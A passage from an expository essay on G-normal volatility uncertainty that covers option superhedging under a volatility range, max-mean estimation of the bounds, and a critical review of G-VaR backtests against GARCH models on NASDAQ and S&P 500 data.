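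On this account, $\hat{\mathbb E}[X^2]=4$ only describes the admitted laws and expresses no caution. Caution enters when someone sets aside a reserve of 4 because of it, and it can also enter earlier, when someone chooses the range. If a supervisor suspects a volatility between 1 and 2 but raises the upper limit to 2.5 "to be safe", the reserve rises to 6.25, and nobody who sees only the model can tell how much of that reflects belief and how much reflects caution.

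In a market, the upper expectation also has a meaning that doesn't depend on believing in the worst law or fearing it. Vorbrink shows that it is the least starting capital a seller needs to cover a contract by trading the underlying share, however the volatility varies within its bounds. The lower expectation is the corresponding limit for a buyer, and any price strictly between the two leaves no opportunity for riskless profit. This interpretation assumes continuous trading at no cost, and it doesn't apply to quantities that can't be traded, such as survey respondents' income.

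### Is a sharp range as arbitrary as a prior?

Someone who finds it impossible to justify a prior over volatility must still choose two exact bounds to use the G-normal distribution, and would have to explain why a volatility of 2.00 is possible but 2.01 is not. A Bayesian can avoid this sharp cutoff by using a prior that falls gradually. She can also treat 1.5 as more plausible than 1.99, which a range alone doesn't allow.

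Raising the highest volatility from 2 to 2.1 raises the reserve for $X^2$ from 4 to 4.41 and the reserve for $X^4$ from 48 to 58.3. But a prior with a gradual tail is no less sensitive to its parameters. If the unknown variance has an inverse gamma distribution, a common choice, then $X$ follows Student's t distribution, whose tails depend on a parameter called the degrees of freedom. If the average square stays at 2.5 and this parameter falls from 6 to 5, the average of $X^4$ rises from 37.5 to 56.25. At 4 it is infinite, and few people could say from experience which of these values is right.

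Specifying a range also assumes less than specifying a prior over the same volatilities. A range takes two numbers, while a prior must assign a probability to every part of the range and to every way the volatility might change over time. The G-normal set contains the laws that result from all such priors, so any Bayesian who accepts the bounds will price $X^2$ between 1 and 4. The range therefore allows for disagreement between Bayesians but does not resolve it. Chen and Epstein acknowledge that no decision theory determines the prior, and none determines the range either.

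A Bayesian can answer that she can match any single decision of the cautious person. Chen and Epstein agree that, within one market equilibrium, their model gives the same result as a suitably distorted reference law, but they reply that the match fails when the same person faces other choices. In the running example, the law $N(0,4)$ reproduces the reserve of 4 for someone who owes $X^2$. Under the same law, however, someone due to receive $X^2$ would count on 4 instead of 1, and the reserve for $X^3$ would be 0. The Bayesian can change her law for each contract, but then she no longer has a prior in any useful sense.

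The Bayesian can also appeal to data, since frequent observations of a price measure its current volatility closely, and a prior over constant volatilities soon stops mattering. Epstein and Ji answer that past data help predict future volatility only if past and future are tightly linked. Their investor knows that her theory is incomplete, and worries about changing influences that she understands poorly and could not identify from the record. Where the volatility has a long and stable record, there is little reason for that worry and the Bayesian is right.

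A more direct remedy for the cliff is to penalise implausible volatilities instead of forbidding them. Suppose variances $v$ between 1 and 4 carry no penalty and higher variances carry a penalty of $(v-4)^2$ per unit of time. The reserve for $X^2$ is then the highest value of $v-(v-4)^2$, which is 4.25 at $v=4.5$. A larger position has to allow for more extreme volatilities. A debt of $10X^2$ has a worst-case variance of 9 and needs a reserve of 65, compared with 42.5 for ten separate reserves of 4.25.

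A penalty on each unit of time makes the boundary of the volatility range less sharp. If the penalty applies to each step of a long sum instead, the limit theorem for convex expectations gives a sharp range again, and the modeller must still decide which volatilities carry no penalty.

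## Estimating the volatility range and testing it on market data

Every number in the running example takes the bounds 1 and 2 as given. Option dealers were the first to need such bounds. For them, an upper expectation is a price at which they can sell a contract and hedge it without risk, as long as the volatility stays inside the range.

### A hedge that works under every law

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike. Avellaneda and colleagues, and Lyons, measured volatility in proportion to the share price $S$. In their model the upper price $V(t,S)$ of an option with time $t$ left solves

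$$\partial_tV=G\big(S^2\,\partial_{SS}V\big)+r\,\big(S\,\partial_SV-V\big),$$

where $r$ is the interest rate. This is the Black–Scholes–Barenblatt equation, and it reduces to the Black–Scholes equation when the two bounds coincide. For an option that expires tomorrow, $S$ barely changes and interest hardly matters. We can then work with the G-heat equation for $u(t,x)$, where $x$ is the price change so far.

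The seller charges $u(1,0)$ and holds $\partial_xu$ shares at every moment, which cancels the first-order effect of price movements. By Itô's formula, this strategy covers the payoff under every law and leaves the surplus $K$.

Xu (2014), in *Robust valuation and risk measurement under model uncertainty*, interprets $K$ as the hedged seller's profit. Suppose a call has a strike of 100, and the share is now at 100 and will change by $X$ points by tomorrow. The bounds on the call's price are 0.40 and 0.80. If the volatility turns out to be 1.5 throughout, the average payoff is 0.60, so a seller who charged 0.80 gains 0.20 on average, as does a buyer who paid 0.40. Xu also shows that the share's expected return drops out of the equation even when it is uncertain, because the hedge cancels all first-order movements, including the trend.

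The surplus is also why these markets have a range of reasonable prices instead of a single one. Vorbrink calls a strategy an arbitrage if it requires no capital, cannot lose under any law, and has a positive probability of profit under at least one law. Selling at exactly the upper price is therefore an arbitrage, because the seller keeps the surplus $K$ whenever the volatility falls short of the worst case. If an arbitrage had to offer a possible profit under every law, the two end prices would also count as reasonable, because the worst-case law leaves no surplus.

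### A call and a call spread

A call's payoff is convex, so its bounds come from the two extreme volatilities. A call spread's payoff is not convex, so the same argument doesn't apply. Suppose a dealer sells the call with strike 100 and buys the one with strike 101. The dealer then owes the amount by which the share price exceeds 100, up to a maximum of 1. The earlier bounds put the reserve for this contract between 0.40 and 0.71, and a change of scale gives its exact value.

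Let $w=\partial_xu$ be the slope of the value. At expiry $w$ is 1 between the strikes and 0 outside them. Differentiating the G-heat equation shows that $w$ spreads like heat, at volatility 2 where it increases with $x$ and volatility 1 where it decreases. If we measure distances from $x=\tfrac23$ in units of 2 to the left and 1 to the right, both strikes are $\tfrac13$ away, so $w$ starts as a symmetric block. It stays symmetric in these units as it spreads, and its peak stays at $\tfrac23$. The worst case is therefore volatility 2 while the share price is below 100.67 and volatility 1 while it is above, until expiry.

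Adding up the slopes gives the upper price as the price, at constant volatility 2, of a wider spread with strikes 100 and 101.33:

$$0.798-0.302\approx0.496 .$$

The same argument for the opposite position gives the lower price, about 0.248. This is the price of a narrower spread, with strikes 100 and 100.67, at constant volatility 1.

| How the dealer values the spread | Lowest price | Highest price |
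|---|---|---|
| One constant volatility between 1 and 2 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Each call at its own worst volatility | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Both calls together, volatility free to vary | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A dealer who uses only the two extreme volatilities would think a price of 0.42 was safe, but the average payout under the switching law is 0.50. The widening factor of $\tfrac43$ is the same as in the tail formula because a spread with very close strikes is a bet on the price ending above a level.

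### Estimating the two bounds

Peng's group estimates the bounds with the max-mean method. They divide daily returns into windows, average the squared returns in each, and take the highest average as the upper variance and the lowest as the lower variance.

The law of large numbers under sublinear expectation justifies this method. Over a long window, the average square behaves like a variable with a maximal distribution on the variance range. Jin and Peng proved that the largest of several independent maximal variables never exceeds the upper variance, the top of that range, and is an unbiased estimate of it. "Unbiased" here means only that the highest expected value of the estimate, over all the laws, equals the upper variance. If the volatility stays at 1 for the whole record, the estimate stays at 1, however long the record is.

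With real data, windows that are too short overstate the volatility range because of sampling noise, while windows that are too long understate it by averaging over different volatility levels. If 1,000 daily returns have a constant volatility of 1.5, the true range is a single point, but a hundred non-overlapping ten-day windows will typically give a range of about 0.7 to 2.3. Four 250-day windows give 1.4 to 1.6. If the volatility instead alternates between 1 and 2 every 50 days, each 250-day window mixes both levels, and the estimated range is about 1.5 to 1.7 even without sampling noise.

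Finer data reduce the conflict. A six-and-a-half-hour trading day contains 78 five-minute returns. If the volatility is constant at 1.5 and these returns are normal, using ten-day windows of five-minute returns narrows the spurious range to about 1.4 to 1.6, although real five-minute prices also contain distortions.

### Forecasting losses

*Improving Value-at-Risk prediction under model uncertainty*, posted in 2018 and published in 2023, uses these estimates to forecast losses on share indices. Its forecast, G-VaR, is the loss whose upper probability equals a chosen level $\alpha$. Inverting the tail formula gives

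$$\text{G-VaR}_\alpha=-\,\overline\sigma\;\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(1+\frac{\underline\sigma}{\overline\sigma}\Big)\right).$$

For volatilities 1 and 2 and $\alpha=1$ per cent this is 4.86, compared with 4.65 for a normal law with volatility 2.

Peng, Yang and Yao tested the forecast on 7,675 daily values of the NASDAQ Composite index, from February 1971 to June 2001, and 4,550 of the S&P 500, from January 2000 to February 2018. They first removed the part of each return that the previous day's return predicts. Each day, they then estimated the bounds from the last 1,000, 500 or 250 days by sliding a shorter window through that history and keeping the highest and lowest average squares of what remained. They compared the forecast with three GARCH models, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and the size of today's return. The first uses normal shocks, the second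 uses skewed shocks with fat tails (the skewed t distribution), and the third adds a separate model of extreme losses.

A good forecast at the 1 per cent level should fail on about 1 day in 100. With a 1,000-day history the results were as follows, with the average forecast loss in per cent:

| Forecast at the 1 per cent level | NASDAQ: days exceeded | NASDAQ: average forecast | S&P 500: days exceeded | S&P 500: average forecast |
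|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal shocks | 2.23% | 2.05 | 2.42% | 2.23 |
| GARCH, skewed t | 1.20% | 2.57 | 1.32% | 2.61 |
| GARCH, skewed t and extreme-value model | 0.97% | 2.70 | 1.21% | 2.70 |
| G-VaR | 0.99% | 2.78 | 1.07% | 4.40 |

G-VaR does very well on failure rates but less well on capital, shown in the last column. On the S&P 500, its failure rate was slightly closer to the target than the best rival's, but it required 63 per cent more capital on an average day. A forecast can have the right failure rate even if its timing is poor. For example, a forecaster who predicts an enormous loss on 98 days out of 100 and no loss on the other two also fails about 1 per cent of the time, because the index falls on roughly one of those two days.

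The method also failed on one index, the CSI 300 of large Chinese companies, where Peng, Yang and Yao found no window length that brought the failure rate to its target.

### Smaller windows and an autoregression

A forecast with poor timing tends to fail in clusters. Peng and Yang (2021), in *Distributional uncertainty of the financial time series measured by G-expectation*, tested for this clustering, and the 2018 forecast failed decisively. They replaced its long windows with between 5 and 15 overlapping windows of 5 to 15 days. They report that this change alone gave poor results on the S&P 500. The forecast worked once they added a simple autoregression, fitted to the last 100 days, that predicts tomorrow's mean, upper variance and lower variance from today's.

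They compared the two versions and the GARCH models on the S&P 500 from 2001 to February 2018. Each p-value below is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the forecast were sound, so a small p-value is evidence against the forecast.

| Forecast at the 1 per cent level | Days exceeded | p-value, failure rate | p-value, clustering | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
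| G-VaR, 2021 version | 1.1% | 0.76 | 1.00 | 3.02 |
| G-VaR, 2018 version | 1.0% | 0.87 | 0.00 | 3.46 |
| GARCH, normal shocks | 2.6% | 0.00 | 0.19 | 2.35 |
| GARCH, skewed t | 1.4% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 2.68 |
| GARCH, skewed t and extreme-value model | 1.4% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.71 |

At the 5 per cent level, the new version and the best GARCH model each pass both tests. On more recent data, the new version's failure rate at that level was 5.2 per cent over the ten years to July 2020. Over the last of those years, which included the crash of March 2020, the rate was 6.8 per cent, which is within the range of chance for a sample of only 250 days.

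The table puts the GARCH models at a disadvantage because their figures come from 250-day histories. The 2018 study reports that the two stronger models do better with 1,000 days. With that longer history, the best of them failed on 1.21 per cent of days and passed the test of its failure rate (p = 0.33).

### Uncertainty or flexible fitting?

Peng, Yang and Yao call the success surprising. They think the most likely explanation is that no single law describes the volatility of returns, but their results suggest a simpler one.

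The study chose the length of the sliding window so that the failure rate over the data would match the target, then tested the match on the same data. It reports 28 p-values for G-VaR across the two indices, the three histories and the various levels, and all are 0.68 or higher. For a forecast fixed in advance, p-values should spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. Tuning produces uniformly high values like these. The GARCH models had no parameter tuned to their failure rate.

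The best window also depends on the risk level. For the S&P 500 with a 1,000-day history, it was 90 days at the 0.3 per cent level, 250 days at 1 per cent and 1,000 days at 5 per cent. The 1,000-day window covers the whole history and so gives only one average. The two volatility bounds then coincide, and G-VaR becomes an ordinary normal forecast with no volatility uncertainty. In the theory, the range is a property of the quantity, so the same range should apply to every payoff. Peng, Yang and Yao reply that a smaller $\alpha$ implies greater volatility and so needs a wider range, and that other models also change their parameters with the risk level. But widening the range for smaller $\alpha$ is also how someone would correct a normal distribution whose tails are too thin for share returns.

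The lower volatility has little effect on the forecast. It moves the argument of $\Phi^{-1}$ between $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$, so for a given upper volatility it can raise the forecast by at most 11 per cent at the 1 per cent level and 19 per cent at the 5 per cent level. The forecast depends mainly on the upper volatility, which is the highest recent average over a window of adjustable length.

A more basic difficulty with aiming for a failure rate of exactly $\alpha$ is that an upper probability is a ceiling. Take an upper probability of 1 per cent. If the volatility were 1 or 2 each day with equal chances, losses would exceed 4.86 on only 0.38 per cent of days, and even with the volatility always at 2, on only 0.75 per cent. A correct range should therefore usually produce fewer failures than $\alpha$. Matching $\alpha$ exactly means either that the market follows the most damaging law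 every day or that the estimated range is too narrow. Peng, Yang and Yao take the first view and describe the worst case as an excellent fit to the data. On that view, though, the worst-case law is being used as an ordinary single law.

Some later work openly leaves out the uncertainty about volatility. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Some empirical studies for the applications of fractional G-Brownian motion in finance*, differentiated the tail formula to get a bell curve with a different width on each side, and fitted it as an ordinary density to the daily returns of four indices from 2004 to 2021. They let either side be the wider one and added an exponent that rescales both widths. They warn that this density is not the G-normal distribution. It fitted much better than a normal curve on all four indices, and better than the Cauchy distribution on all but the S&P 500.

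That comparison is also flawed, because the normal curve used the standard deviation of the data, 1.19 per cent a day for the S&P 500, while the two-sided curve was fitted to the shape of the histogram. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of only about 0.72 per cent. Its advantage comes from the tall centre of the histogram, and it understates the large losses that a risk manager cares about. Its two widths, about 0.66 and 0.78 per cent, are close together, so most of the improvement came from narrowing the curve and little from having two volatilities.

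The two G-VaR studies share Peng and Yang as authors, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Peng and Yang have published their code, which makes an independent replication easy to attempt. A fair test would choose a single window for all risk levels using data up to some date, then compare G-VaR's failures, clustering and average capital with GARCH's on later data. Newer work has mostly extended the model to other problems. *Pareto frontier of portfolio investment under volatility uncertainty and short-sale constraints market* (2026) applies it to portfolio choice, and Fu and Lang use simulation to check their bounds on radio detection errors. Their simulation shows that the mathematics is right but does not test whether real noise is G-normal.

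### Safe bounds and tradable prices

A dealer who quotes the upper price may never sell anything. If competitors price the call with strike 100 at volatility 1.5, they charge 0.60, and nobody will pay the dealer's 0.80. Xu concedes that a very wide volatility range makes the hedging cost so high that it is meaningless.

A dealer can reduce the safety margin by pricing the whole book together and using other options as part of the hedge. Suppose the call with strike 101 trades at 0.23, its price at volatility 1.5. The dealer sells the first call, buys the second for 0.23, and needs about 0.50 to cover the remaining spread. The total is 0.72 instead of 0.80, which cuts the safety margin over the competitors' price by more than a third. Further options can reduce it again. Some margin remains as long as the volatility can vary in ways that the traded options do not cover, and a dealer who insists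 on covering all of that risk will lose business to those who don't.

### Can data refute a range?

Peng and Yang quote a universality theorem that seems to make the model fit any data. For any bounded sequence of variables, there is a stronger sublinear expectation, one that gives every payoff at least as high a value, under which the variables are independent and identically distributed in Peng's sense. An extreme example shows how trivial this can be. If daily returns never exceed 20 per cent in either direction, and we assume only that each lies between −20 and 20 per cent, then every return has the same maximal distribution and past returns place no restriction on the next one.

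Peng and Yang value the theorem because it lets them assume that real data are independent and identically distributed. But this assumption means nothing until someone limits the set of laws. The theorem also does not guarantee the mean-free condition that the central limit theorem needs. In the example, the mean of each return can be anything from −20 to 20.

Market data can provide evidence against the bounds. Suppose the volatility never exceeds 2 and changes only between days, with normal returns within each day. The average of 100 squared returns then exceeds 6 with probability below 0.001, under every law in the set and however the volatility reacts to the past. Such an average would be strong evidence against the upper bound. This kind of test cannot refute a range that is too wide, because calm days never rule out a higher volatility.

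Data are even less help with the claim that the volatility follows no probability law. Suppose the record shows 40 days at volatility 1, 20 days at volatility 2 and then 30 days at volatility 1. The volatility might have moved without any law, or it might have switched according to a daily coin toss. The coin-toss description is a single law in the G-normal set. Whatever the record, some law in the set gives it at least as much probability as any other law in the set, so a good fit is never evidence for the whole set over that one law.

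This is a serious objection for a forecaster, who wants to know how often losses will occur, because the set gives only limits on that frequency. It matters much less to the seller of an option, whose hedge works on any path with volatility inside the bounds, whether or not a probability law produced that path. The seller's risk is that volatility goes outside the bounds, for example to 3.
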